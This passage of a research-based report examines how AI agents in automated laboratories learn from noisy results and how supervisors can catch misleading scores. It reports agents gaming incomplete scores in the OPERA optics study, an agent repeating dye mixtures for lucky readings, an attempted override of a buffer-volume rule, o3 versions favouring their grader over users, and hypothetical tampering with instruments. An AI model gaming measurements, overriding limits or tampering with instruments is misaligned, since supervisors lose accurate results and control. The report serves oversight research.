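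Retesting works because a lucky error doesn't carry over to fresh samples. Four new copies of the winner would, on average, show no advantage. Averaging the new readings with the old ones would still leave an apparent lead of about 14%, so the laboratory should judge the winner by the new readings alone. Retesting the ten apparent leaders with 16 fresh copies each would take 160 wells, compared with 4,000 for the original search. The standard error would fall to 4.25%, and the best of ten equal recipes would look only about 6.5% better than average.

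In a real search, some recipes are better than others, so the winner's lead comes partly from merit and partly from luck. If the true differences between recipes and the errors follow bell curves of equal width, about half of the winner's lead is real on average.

Drift makes the calculation worse because errors within a batch are no longer independent. If whole plates also differ from one another by 10%, four copies on one plate have a standard error of about 13%, and adding more copies to that plate cannot bring it below 10%. Putting one copy on each of four plates lowers the standard error to just under 10% and uses the same number of wells.

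When an agent learns from its results, a reading that is good by chance also affects what it does next. The agent may spend the following round on variants of a recipe that was never better than the rest. To a supervisor, this looks like a sensible response to a strong result, and the mistake becomes clear only a full cycle later, when the variants perform poorly.

### Do language models use the results at all?

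An agent's later choices can look informed by experiments even if it ignores the results, because language models are already trained on a lot of biology. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested for this by giving an agent false feedback. The agent looked for genes that produce a chosen effect when researchers switch them off. In each of five rounds, it picked 128 genes from more than 18,000, and software looked up the outcomes in a table of past measurements. In a second version, the software shuffled the outcomes among the genes, which should make an agent do worse if it learns from results.

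The agents did about equally well with true and shuffled outcomes. The agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 hits (genes with the desired effect) on one dataset with true outcomes and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On three of the five datasets, the shuffled version did slightly better. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the agents relied on prior knowledge and did not adapt to feedback. On most of the datasets, conventional statistical methods beat agents built on two small open models.

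Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a newer model. They used records from Cell Painting, a method that stains cells with fluorescent dyes and measures thousands of features in the images. In each campaign, the agent chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds from a library of about 8,000, looking for genes that affected one feature. The researchers compared eight set-ups on ten features, with ten repeats of each, which makes 800 campaigns. The averages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for two methods without a language model were:

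| What guided the choice | Hits in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 11.0 |
| Language model with shuffled outcomes | 18.4 |
| A simple form of Bayesian optimisation | 19.5 |
| Language model without outcomes | 20.4 |
| Language model with true outcomes | 29.3 |
| Language model with true outcomes, extra measurements and a running list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

The best agent found 53.4% more hits than the same model without feedback. When the agent found a hit in a group of proteins that work together, it tested other members of the group. The software made this easier by listing the most common prefixes in the names of the genes that were hits, since shared prefixes often mark gene families.

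Bad data can mislead an agent that learns from its results. Shuffling the outcomes did no clear harm on average, but on the three hardest features it reduced discoveries by roughly 30% to 40% compared with no feedback, because the agent followed false hits into unproductive gene families. Reliable results therefore matter more for an agent that learns from them than for one that ignores them.

The model's ability to follow instructions seems to explain part of the disagreement. Feedback brought no reliable gain with the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 45% of the genes that model proposed were real but missing from the library, so the software replaced them with random picks. The figure for Sonnet 4.6 was 9%. Wainrib and colleagues caution that the newer model also differs in other ways.

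The researchers simulated their 800 campaigns on recorded data instead of running new laboratory experiments. Each campaign that used a language model cost about $1.50 in model fees, and results were available immediately. Testing the same gene always gave the same result, without the random variation or batch effects of a working laboratory. The researchers leave open how well the agents would learn from noisy or delayed feedback.

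Edwards and colleagues, whose CRISPR study also used recorded data, revisited both findings with 20 gene screens that their own model had not trained on. They withheld the outcomes instead of shuffling them, and scored each method by how many times more hits it found than random selection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.71 with the outcomes and 4.38 without them. GLM-5.1, an open model, scored 4.00 and 3.65. Feedback therefore raised the scores by about 8% and 10%, far less than in the Cell Painting study, and most of each model's success came from its prior knowledge.

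The best results came when a language model chose which genes to test in the first three rounds, when there was little evidence to learn from, and AssayFormer, the specialised model trained on past screens, chose them in the other seven. The combination scored 5.67 and found 27.7% of all hits after testing about 5% of the genes. Gemini alone scored 4.71, and AssayFormer alone 4.83.

The three studies suggest that recent language models do learn from experimental results, but how much they learn depends heavily on the dataset. In the Cell Painting data, for example, related genes tend to be hits together, so one hit gives a strong clue about where to look next. None of the three studies ran a new experiment, and Edwards and colleagues also treated each recorded outcome as fixed. The evidence is therefore about learning from clean, immediate results, which laboratories rarely have.

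### The dye-identification study

Tests with new physical experiments are much smaller. Delley and colleagues ran their dye-mixture tests on VERID, Google's software for connecting agents to a laboratory through a digital twin. The agent, an early version of the Gemini 4 Argon model, had to identify four mixtures, each containing two of four food dyes. An automated system prepared the mixtures and supplied the four pure dyes. The agent had one 96-well plate, a limited number of pipette tips and an overhead colour camera. It could dilute the unknown mixtures, add known dye to them, or make comparison samples.

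This is hard because a colour camera records only red, green and blue light, which gives three readings for four unknown amounts. The yellow, green and blue dyes are especially easy to confuse. The agent had to find dilutions and additions that made similar mixtures behave differently.

A plate reader that the agent couldn't use measured sealed samples of the mixtures to provide a hidden reference. The score measures the gap between the true and estimated mixtures in millinats, and zero is perfect. For each mixture, the main part of the formula adds 0.03 to each dye's share, takes the square root, and rescales the four numbers to add up to one. If p stands for the true numbers and q for the agent's, the error is the sum of p × ln(p/q), multiplied by 1,000. A smaller term penalises errors in total concentration. If a mixture is half red and half blue, an estimate of 70% red and 30% blue gives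 an error of about 16 millinats, while mistaking the blue dye for green gives about 440. The final score is the average over the four mixtures.

| Challenge | Inherited lessons | Agent with several rounds | Agent with one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 85 | 205 |
| 2A | No | 307 | 142 |
| 2B | Yes, from the matching agent in 2A | 58 | 162 |

In Challenge 2A, the agent with several rounds got worse as it went on. It had tried to resolve doubtful mixtures by adding concentrated dye, but the dye saturated the camera and the amounts were too small for the robot to dispense consistently. The agent identified both problems from mismatches between its measurements and its fitted curves, and it wrote down limits for its successor.

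The successor first photographed the empty and filled wells and ran a sparse set of dilutions, which brought its error to 137. In the second and last round, it compared its leading guesses with the unknowns at four matched concentrations. This corrected a mistaken identification, and the error fell to 58. An average error of 307 is about what would result from naming one wrong dye in nearly three of the four mixtures, while 58 is less than a single such mistake would add.

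The written lessons plausibly contributed to the large improvement, but this comparison can't show how much. There was only one run of each kind, and the mixtures changed between 2A and 2B, so the second set may have been easier for this approach. In Challenge 1, an agent with no inherited lessons scored 85, much closer to 58 than to 307. A convincing test would run many agents on the same mixtures, some with the lessons and some without.

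Challenge 2A also shows that more feedback does not always help. The agent that committed everything in one round had an error of 142, less than half that of the agent that kept experimenting. The second agent's decline was visible only against the hidden reference, so a supervisor who saw only its measurements accumulate could easily have thought it was making progress.

### Practice with quick feedback

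*LabEvolver* gives stronger evidence that stored experience helps a physical robot, though on tasks with much faster feedback. The system controls an arm with a gripper, a camera, an electronic balance and a water-quality meter. It stores each lesson with the conditions in which it helped. One lesson for making a solution of pH 5 was to add about 8 grams of acid before measuring again when the starting pH was 7.74.

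The system practised pouring 40 times, adjusting how fast the wrist turned and how early it stopped. In three test pours of 20 grams of water, its average error was 0.08 grams, compared with 0.13 grams in three pours by a hand-tuned controller, and it took about half as long. With settings adapted to the liquid (water, sugar solution or olive oil) and the amount (10 to 40 grams), 41 of 43 further pours came within 0.2 grams of the target.

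The pH tests used three language models, with one reported result for each model and set-up. The system took an average of about 13 minutes to reach pH 5 with stored experience and 25 minutes without it. Safety checks blocked two proposed actions across the three runs with stored experience and 18 across the three runs without it. But 15 of those 18 came from a single run with the smallest model, Qwen3.5, which also accounted for most of the time saved. For the other two models, the average time fell by about 18%.

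In a harder task, the robot had to control pH and electrical conductivity together, even though adding one liquid can change both. When it could use records of similar tasks, but none with the same target, it needed 11 additions instead of 21 and finished in less than half the time.

These tasks suit learning by practice because a balance responds while the liquid is still flowing, and a pH meter soon after each addition. If each result took 20 hours, as in the protein study, 40 practice trials run one after another would take more than a month. Slow results would also leave wrong lessons in memory longer. The system deletes unused lessons and raises or lowers the scores of others as new tasks provide evidence about them, so a wrong lesson can survive until enough tasks have tested it.

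### Rewards along the way

One way to handle slow results is to reward an agent for reaching milestones. A robot that transfers liquid must put the pipette tip into a tube, draw up liquid, lift the tip out, move it over a dish and dispense. If the only reward comes at the end, a robot that fails near the last step learns little about the steps it got right.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Keyframe-Guided Structured Rewards for Reinforcement Learning in Long-Horizon Laboratory Robotics*, gave a robot arm intermediate rewards on four physical tasks. Their software picked out the moments in recordings of human demonstrations when the movement changed sharply. A second model used these moments to predict eight milestones for each new attempt. The robot earned a bonus when its camera images looked enough like the next milestone. The bonuses rose from about 0.4 for the first milestone to 2.6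 for the last and totaled 10. The robot also lost 0.05 for every time step, which discouraged slow attempts. A comparison robot with the same underlying model and time penalty received a single reward of 10 for finishing.

After 40 to 60 minutes of training, the robot with intermediate rewards succeeded in 82% of attempts on average, compared with 47% for the other. Nearly all of the difference came from two tasks. With intermediate rewards, success rose from 10% to 100% at transferring liquid and from 50% to 100% at removing the lid of a dish. Success at loading a centrifuge tube rose only from 40% to 50%, and success at attaching a pipette tip fell from 90% to 80%. The rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten test attempts per task, so the smaller differences could be chance.

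Milestones can also reward the wrong behavior. When Qiu and colleagues spaced them evenly in time, the sequence for liquid transfer included only 40% of the essential steps. It often omitted inserting the tip into the tube and drawing up the liquid, and the researchers report that using this sequence led to collisions with the tube wall. Even well-chosen milestones rely on comparing camera images. The researchers acknowledge that reflections and transparent objects can disrupt this comparison, and much laboratory equipment is transparent. An empty tip inside a tube could look enough like a full one to earn the bonus for drawing up liquid.

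People watched the training and took over when the robot did something unsafe or unhelpful, which they needed to do less often as it improved. Such close supervision is practical for an hour with one robot arm, but much harder for a campaign that runs day and night for months.

A laboratory can also use intermediate readings without turning them into rewards. Chen and colleagues describe agents that use observations during a protocol to revise their expectations and choose later steps. In an example from Delley and colleagues, a sample turns cloudy early on, which may mean that a compound has come out of solution. The agent or a supervisor can act on that sign hours before the final measurement. Because the agent isn't rewarded for a clear sample, it has no incentive to produce one at the expense of the experiment.

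## Can a measured result improve while the experiment does not?

Yes, and an agent that learns from its score can make this happen repeatedly. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave language models simulated optics experiments with only a score to guide them. Depending on the instructions, 23.6% to 39.0% of the models' decisions raised the score without improving the physical result, so someone watching only the score would have mistaken them for progress.

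### Four explanations for a misleading score

Suppose an agent is searching for recipes that make more green fluorescent protein, and its reward is the green light that a plate reader detects. One recipe reads 30% brighter than the rest, but its wells contain no extra protein. Several things could have happened:

| Explanation | What happened here | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The reader happened to read high on those wells | Fresh copies of the recipe lose the lead |
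| Measurement artefact | One ingredient glows green by itself | The lead survives repeats, and also appears in wells that can't make protein |
| Specification gaming | The agent keeps adding the glowing ingredient because the score goes up | Over many rounds, its choices follow the score upwards while a separate protein measurement stays flat |
| Deliberate interference | The agent changes the reader's settings to make the wells look brighter | Logs trace the change to the agent, and further tests show that it made the change in order to raise the reading |

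These explanations can overlap. An artefact leads to specification gaming once it starts to guide the agent's choices, as when an agent adds more and more of the glowing ingredient. Random error can also lead to specification gaming, as when Claude Opus 5 repeated near-identical dye mixtures to get a lucky reading.

Repeating a measurement distinguishes luck from an artefact, but it can't show what caused the artefact. In the dilutions by Delley and colleagues, the pipette tips pressed against the bottom of the wells, which would have distorted the results from a second plate in the same way.

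Intent is much harder to establish. A Bayesian optimiser would also add more of the glowing ingredient, although it has no concept of a plate reader. A false positive therefore doesn't show that an agent knew the reading was wrong, let alone that it wanted to mislead anyone. A broken rule, such as GPT-5's attempt to override a buffer volume at Ginkgo, doesn't show this either. Even if a log recorded that an agent changed the reader's settings, the change could be innocent, because people also turn down a detector when a sample is too bright for it. A more informative test would be to put the same agent in a situation where the change lowers its score. If it still makes the change, it probably wasn't trying to raise its score.

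### OPERA and the hidden reference

It is usually hard to measure how often scores mislead an agent, because nobody knows the true result. Xu and colleagues got around this by using digital twins, in which the software knows the true state of the experiment and can hide it from the agent. They simulated three optical tasks:

- In beam shaping, the agent adjusts a programmable mask so that laser light forms a chosen pattern.
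- In structured-light reconstruction, it projects patterns onto an object and works out the object's shape from camera images.
- In interferometry, it combines light waves and infers their relative phase, which can reveal the shape of a surface, from the bright and dark fringes they make.

At each step, the agent chose an operation, combined several, or wrote a new one from permitted parts. Software checked the operation, ran it and counted the resources it used against a fixed budget. The agent then received a score based on what the simulated instrument had observed. In half of the experimental conditions, it also received what Xu and colleagues call residuals, separate readings of how far particular physical conditions are from where they should be. In beam shaping, for example, one residual measures light that falls outside the intended area. The agent never saw the true performance,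 which the researchers calculated afterwards by comparing its result with the hidden reference.

A decision counted as a false improvement if the score rose by more than its normal variation between repeats but true performance did not. In symbols, the condition is ΔS > a and ΔP ≤ b, where S is the score, P is true performance, and a and b are the two tolerances. If both tolerances were 0.02, a decision that raised the score from 0.70 to 0.78 and true performance from 0.60 to 0.61 would count.

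The analysis covers 7,486 valid decisions on 90 problems. One set of instructions asked only for the next valid operation, and the other told the agent to prioritise an immediate rise in the score.

| Instruction | False improvements with the score alone | With the score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid operation | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Prioritise raising the score | 39.0% | 1.9% |

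In beam shaping, the score could rise while light spread outside the intended area, because the score didn't fully count the stray light. In structured-light reconstruction, the agent could appear to cover more of the object without gaining more valid depth measurements. False improvements were less common in interferometry, where a better fit to the fringes usually meant a better reconstruction.

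Xu and colleagues tested why the residuals helped. In a separate comparison, false improvements made up 39.5% of decisions when the agent received only the score, 11.6% when it also received the residuals combined into one number, and 2.3% when it received them separately. The agent can tell from a combined number that something is wrong, but not what to fix. Labelling each residual with a name, units and limits also saved the agent 8.6% of its full budget, and describing the physical condition behind it saved another 5.3%.

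The extra information also changed which operations the agent chose. At some decision points, the researchers copied the simulation and tried the agent's choice alongside five alternatives. In structured-light reconstruction, the agent picked the best of the six 2% of the time with the score alone and 34% of the time with residuals. Random picks would have been best about 17% of the time, so the score alone seems to have led to worse choices than chance, although this test used only three groups of problems.

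On 270 further problems, agents with residuals reached the target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases. Xu and colleagues compared them with four simpler strategies, which succeeded in 33.9% to 60.1% of cases. In one of those strategies, agents received meaningless numbers that resembled the residuals, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. But in interferometry under unfamiliar conditions, 12 of the 40 runs with residuals that reached the target later fell below it.

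Most of the benefit seems to come from the residuals, not the language model. A fixed rule that used the same residuals needed only 0.9% more of the budget overall. The language model did better in unfamiliar conditions, and the rule did slightly better in familiar ones. This helps oversight because a fixed rule is much easier to inspect than a language model.

OPERA is strong evidence that incomplete scores mislead agents, but its percentages don't estimate how often real laboratories report false results. They count single decisions, some of which may not have harmed the final result. The higher rate also comes from an instruction to put the score first. The agents made all their decisions in simulation, where feedback is quick and the true answer is stored in a file. The researchers later ran the chosen procedures on three real instruments but froze them first, so no agent learned from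 a real measurement. The main comparison used GPT-5.1, DeepSeek v4 pro and Qwen 3.7 Max with their reasoning modes off, though the gap persisted in a separate test where GPT-5.1 could reason.

The method also requires people to anticipate what could go wrong, because a residual can detect stray light only if someone has already thought of it. That is manageable for a laser and a camera, but harder for a mixture of broken-open cells whose chemistry nobody fully understands.

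### A-Lab and its X-ray patterns

The dispute over A-Lab was about the software used to identify what the laboratory had made. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. The original abstract, which the research site QxMD still reproduces, reported 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. With some human intervention, the count rose to 43.

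A-Lab's robots mixed and heated ingredients, then measured the product by powder X-ray diffraction. A crystal's repeating arrangement of atoms scatters X-rays more strongly at some angles than others, which gives a pattern of peaks. Software compared this pattern with the one expected from the target material and classified the synthesis as a success or a failure. If it classified the synthesis as a failure, it changed the recipe and tried again.

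This arrangement makes false successes more damaging than false failures. The laboratory wastes another attempt after a false failure, but after a false success it stops looking and adds the compound to its list of discoveries.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed all 43 products and concluded that none was a new material. In their view, A-Lab had misidentified most of them and correctly identified a smaller number that were already known. Three of the known compounds were published after the database snapshot used for the predictions, so the snapshot could not have included them.

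The main scientific problem was disorder. In a mixture of table salt and potassium chloride, sodium and potassium atoms can occupy the same kind of position in the crystal at random. If they alternate regularly instead, the result may count as a different material. The regular version can produce extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, but if the atoms have similar numbers of electrons, the two versions may look the same under X-rays. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds that A-Lab was trying to make. A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, a database that lists no disordered compounds, so a target could look new even when chemists already knew its disordered version.

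Leeman and colleagues also criticised the automated fitting. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model crystal until its calculated pattern resembles the measured one. A less symmetrical model has more numbers to adjust, so it can fit better without being more accurate. They argue that a laboratory should therefore also test whether known materials, including leftover ingredients, explain the pattern. Looking only for a match with the target is a poor test because several structures can match the same pattern.

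Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later corrected the paper. *Author Correction* notes concerns about whether diffraction had identified the structures unambiguously and about the original claims of novelty. According to an online summary, *Author correction*, "novel" now means new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The summary also reports that a manual re-analysis supported the platform's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported successes (the original count was 41). The authors removed the other four, which were inconclusive, from the count. The paper's title also seems to have changed. A University of Minnesota record still lists it as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, while other records say "inorganic materials".

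The correction largely concedes the point about novelty. The two sides still disagree widely about identification. The critics think most products were misidentified, while the re-analysis supports 36 of 40. They may disagree partly because they use different standards. A powder can contain the right elements and give nearly the right pattern without showing the regular atomic arrangement that would make it a new material. Anyone citing the 36 as evidence of what an autonomous laboratory can do should first check which standard each identification meets.

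The critics object to misread patterns and a weak definition of "new". Their evidence doesn't show that A-Lab gamed its score or tried to deceive anyone. The dispute still matters for oversight because the software's errors became a headline result in *Nature*, and people outside the project found them. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) reports that the dispute first attracted wide attention through posts on X by Robert Palgrave, one of the critics.

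### Google's sticky DNA

Researchers at Google had a better outcome because their experiment included measurements that could expose a false success. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) had agents design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a chosen target. The targets were two human proteins: thrombin, which helps blood clot, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle.

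Researchers attached the target protein to tiny magnetic beads, mixed in a pool of roughly a thousand candidate DNA strands, washed away whatever didn't stick, and sequenced what remained. A strand that became more common after washing appeared to be a good binder. But strands that stick to the beads themselves, or to almost any protein, also become more common. The researchers therefore tested the same pool on bare beads and on beads carrying a different protein.

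In the second round against myoglobin, the simple measure improved while the experiment got worse:

| Result for myoglobin | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands in the whole pool that at least doubled their share | 6.5% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| New designs that still counted as binders after correction for bare beads | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Binders that stuck to myoglobin and not to the other proteins tested | 75.0% | 19.1% | 72.4% |

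The agents had relied heavily on G-quadruplexes, compact folds in DNA rich in the base guanine. This was reasonable because such folds are common among published aptamers, but many strands with these folds stuck to nearly everything. Of the 89 binders in the second-round comparison, 72 also stuck to something other than myoglobin. Strands designed for thrombin bound myoglobin twice as often as strands designed for myoglobin did.

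An agent given the raw sequencing counts found, without human help, that 97% of the strands that stuck to the wrong proteins were G-quadruplexes. For the third round, the agents moved most of the myoglobin designs to other shapes, which produced 180 of that round's 184 new binders.

The journalist 张 (2026) writes in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that the system seemed to have found better molecules until added controls showed that they did not really recognise the target. Cutts and colleagues describe bare-bead tests in every round and a third protein added to the comparison in round two. The agent deserves credit for the diagnosis, but it could make it only because people had built the right comparisons into the experiment.

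It is unclear how much the agent's reasoning contributed to the recovery. Cutts and colleagues did not run a matching campaign without feedback or with a simpler algorithm, and they changed the agent software after the first round. A fixed rule that subtracted the bare-bead signal and favoured the best remaining shapes might also have recovered.

The study also shows why a laboratory shouldn't replace this kind of measurement with a computer prediction. Boltz-2, a program that predicts how molecules fit together, gave 25 third-round designs high confidence scores, but none of them was a binder. It tended to give higher scores to the same compact folds that stuck to everything.

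### When a misleading reading becomes training data

A false reading does more damage if it changes the model that chooses later experiments. Cutts and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts strands into likely binders and non-binders, on early results without the bare-bead correction. It learned to treat runs of guanine as a sign of binding, which was an artefact in its training data, and its predictions on later pools were in the wrong direction. The classifier had no goals and no control over the laboratory.

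A language model trained by reinforcement learning might even learn to favor what its grader wants over what its users or developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

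That result is about software, but a plausible inference is that a model trained on laboratory measurements could also come to favour whatever raises the reading, even when it has information that its users want something else. Periodic Labs, which plans to train on its own experiments, would be one place to look for this. An X-ray detector has no preferences, and it may be harder to fool than a program that marks answers. But the software that turns its signal into a reward can make mistakes, as the A-Lab dispute suggests, and a model could learn to exploit them.

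An agent that interfered with an instrument would be going a step further. Neither OPERA nor the aptamer study reports an agent doing this, but neither was a good test of whether one would. OPERA's agents made their decisions in simulation, so there was no physical instrument to tamper with. In the aptamer study, people did the bench work and sent the agents the counts. But the agents wrote their own analysis programs, so they helped decide what counted as a success. The researchers calculated all the published success rates separately, using their own fixed procedure, which is a sensible precaution for any laboratory that lets an agent analyse its own results.

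### What the usual checks catch, and what they miss

**Controls** are the most direct way to catch an artefact, since they measure a sample in which the supposed cause is absent. In the aptamer study, correcting for bare beads removed 36% to 55% of apparent binders. But a control rules out only the alternative it was designed to test. Cutts and colleagues did not test whether their myoglobin binders also bind to haemoglobin, a closely related protein in blood, so "specific" here means only that the strands did not bind to the other proteins in the experiment.

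Badly analysed controls can also mislead. An agent found that the bead correction used for myoglobin would have created extra false positives for thrombin, and proposed a different test. The laboratory also had no positive control (a sample known to work) for myoglobin. None of the four published myoglobin aptamers it tried bound in this assay, although all four published thrombin aptamers did.

A second instrument helps when its errors can have different causes from the first's. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 recipes that don't work, and its assay wrongly passes 5% of them, or 50. If a second assay also has a 5% false-positive rate but its errors are unrelated to the first's, only about two or three recipes will pass both. If the same glowing ingredient causes false positives in both assays, all 50 could pass. A second instrument of the same type may therefore add much less protection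 than its price suggests.

Xu and colleagues checked the camera's reconstruction in their structured-light test against a good independent instrument, a laser microscope that measures height in a different way. Cutts and colleagues made a useful but less independent check. They synthesised eight thrombin candidates individually and measured their binding by fluorescence instead of sequencing. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.90, so an error in copying or sequencing the DNA is unlikely to explain them. But both methods attached thrombin to the same kind of magnetic bead, so they could share some problems. The researchers recommend measuring binding without fluorescent labels next, and they have not yet measured the myoglobin binders individually.

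Having an outside company do the measurement protects against a different source of error, which is that a developer may grade its own product generously. Anthropic had two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, make and test proteins that Claude had designed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. But if the assay itself is flawed, an outside company could reproduce the flaw exactly.

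**Blinded references** are samples or answers that the laboratory knows and the agent doesn't. Examples include OPERA's hidden state and the plate reader that the agent could not use in Google's dye challenges. They can reveal that an agent's score is diverging from its true performance, even if nobody knows why. However, a discovery laboratory doesn't know the answer for the material it most wants to find. It can hide known samples among the unknown ones, but good results on the known samples don't guarantee good results on something new. A hidden reference also becomes less useful if people repeatedly use it to choose between agents, because they start selecting agents that happen to do well on it.

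**Retests** catch a candidate that won by luck, but they usually miss an artefact. When a second person repeated Google's third round, the two sets of results agreed on 90.4% of strands for myoglobin before the bead correction. This suggests that the procedure is repeatable, but a strand that sticks to beads will do so for both people. When a laboratory retests, it should change something, such as the operator, the batch of materials or the method, depending on which explanation it wants to rule out.

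**Human inspection** can find problems that nobody wrote a check for. Specialists recognised known materials in A-Lab's X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab team relied on a manual re-analysis to defend its results. Automated judges cannot yet fully replace human inspection. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that control physical equipment, cites a test of 13 AI systems that judged from images whether a robot had succeeded. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a judge recognises successes and failures. The best system scored 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

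Human oversight has limits too. Leonel da Silva and colleagues worry that young scientists who grow up with automated laboratories won't learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong, and may miss faults that an experienced person would notice. Volume is a more immediate problem. A few specialists can examine 43 X-ray patterns, but Google's study involved sequencing 4,405 DNA constructs. 张 reports that Google's researchers still need to review sequences, check plans and supervise the robots. In the aptamer study, though, the agents' orders went to the DNA manufacturer without anyone curating individual sequences.

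## How can an experiment cause harm before it gives a result?

Controls, retests and second instruments can catch a wrong result, but only after the experiment has run. By then a vessel may have overheated or leaked, and the sample that reaches the detector may still look normal. If an agent's reward depends only on that sample, the reward will not steer it toward safer experiments.

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of technology and policy, treats unintentional harm as a safety problem and intentional harm as a security problem. An accidental leak is a safety problem, and it can happen without a malicious user or a deceptive agent.

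### Two routes to the same product

Suppose an agent earns one point for each percentage point of yield and compares two routes to the same compound. Both yield 80%, so both score 80. In the first route, a pump adds an ingredient slowly and the mixture stays near 40 °C. In the second, the pump adds it all at once. The reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, the pressure rises, and some vapour escapes past a seal. The mixture then cools and still gives good product. The second route may also leave some of the ingredient unused in the waste, where it can react with leftovers from an earlier experiment hours after the agent receives its score.

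The reward depends on how the experiment ends, so it can be high even if the experiment was dangerous partway through. For example, a run is safe only if the temperature stays below the limit throughout. Adding the average temperature to the reward would hardly help, because two minutes at 150 °C raise the average of an eight-hour run at 40 °C by less than half a degree.

Rewarding speed makes this worse, because the dangerous method is often faster. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, describes an AI planner that orders a single large dose of catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction) to save time. A simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command, and the planner spreads the dose over 30 minutes instead. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented case but names no laboratory, date or chemicals, so it is more useful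 as an illustration than as evidence.

Some processes are also too fast for a person watching them to interrupt. *Safe-SDL* mentions flash Joule heating, a way of making materials that can heat them to over 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

### From a wrong assumption to a leak

An accident can happen even when every machine does exactly what the software tells it to do. Here is a generic example:

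1. Staff refill a bottle with a more concentrated solution than usual and forget to update the inventory.
2. The agent assumes that the bottle holds the old solution and plans to add 5 millilitres to a warm vessel.
3. The checking software confirms that the bottle exists, the pump can deliver 5 millilitres, and the vessel has room. The command is valid.
4. The pump delivers exactly 5 millilitres.
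5. The mixture heats up faster than the cooling system can handle, and vapour leaks from a seal.
6. Hours later, the detector measures the yield.

*Safe-SDL* calls the difference between a well-formed command and a physically safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". Learning from the result can make things worse. If a recipe causes a leak but gives a good yield, the agent tries similar recipes, and the leak may happen again. If the yield is poor, the agent avoids the recipe because of the yield rather than the leak.

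A faulty sensor can start the same chain. Suppose the inventory is correct, but a temperature probe has slipped out of the liquid and reads 15 degrees too low. The agent reasons correctly from the reading and orders more heat, which again is a valid command. A digital twin may miss the problem too, because it gets its temperature from the same probe. A second probe in a different place would be more likely to reveal it.

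*Safe-SDL* describes a case in which a measurement misled an autonomous chemistry system in this way. The synthesis made the intended compound along with a byproduct of the same mass. The laboratory's mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass and charge, couldn't distinguish the two, so the software counted the step as a success and continued, producing a complex mixture. The harm was mainly scientific, but with more reactive materials the next step could have been dangerous. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass by their structure.

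In an ordinary laboratory, a chemist might notice fumes or a stirrer that sounds wrong and intervene before the experiment causes harm. *Safe-SDL* points out that traditional safety rules assume someone is there to notice. An agent can detect only what the sensors people have installed can measure.

### Low scores, failed runs and forbidden actions

No score can make a forbidden action acceptable, so the software has to remove it from the options before comparing their scores. Subtracting points for dangerous behaviour doesn't rule it out, because a larger gain can outweigh the penalty. If overheating loses the agent 30 points and the hotter route earns 40 more points for product, the agent will still choose the hotter route.

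Chen and colleagues separate two reasons for ruling out an experiment. An infeasible experiment can't work, for example because the liquid is too thick for the pipette. A safety rule prohibits certain compositions or procedures, whether or not they would work. Confusing the two is risky because a dangerous experiment can be feasible and may even give the best result. Harmless experiments that can't work are also common, such as AlphaFlow's failed sequences, which each used only a tiny droplet.

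Bayesian optimisation handles **known constraints** easily. The dye robot's four volumes must add up to 250 microlitres, so its optimiser searches only recipes with that total. The same approach works for any limit people can write down beforehand, such as a maximum temperature or a ban on mixing two particular ingredients.

**Unknown constraints** are harder to handle because a laboratory may not know which mixtures will clog its tubing until it tries some. One published approach fits a second statistical model to past successes and failures to estimate the probability that an untried recipe will work. The optimiser multiplies this probability by the recipe's expected improvement. If recipe A has an expected improvement of 10 points and a 50% chance of working, its priority is 5. Recipe B has an expected improvement of 6 points and a 95% chance of working, so its priority is 5.7 and the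 laboratory tries B. Chen and colleagues report that learning these constraints from failed runs can substantially reduce waste.

Multiplying a recipe's promised gain by its chance of success is a sensible way to set its priority when failure means a clogged tube, but not when it means a ruptured vessel. If a recipe promised 20 points and had a 50% chance of failure, its priority would be 10, and the optimiser would accept that risk. The optimiser also learns which recipes fail partly by running some that do.

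Uncertainty can make a recipe more attractive to ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but methods for safe exploration count it against the recipe when a dangerous limit is involved. Suppose the pressure must stay below 4 bar, and the software adds three times the uncertainty to each prediction to get a cautious estimate:

| Recipe | Predicted pressure | Uncertainty | Cautious estimate | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
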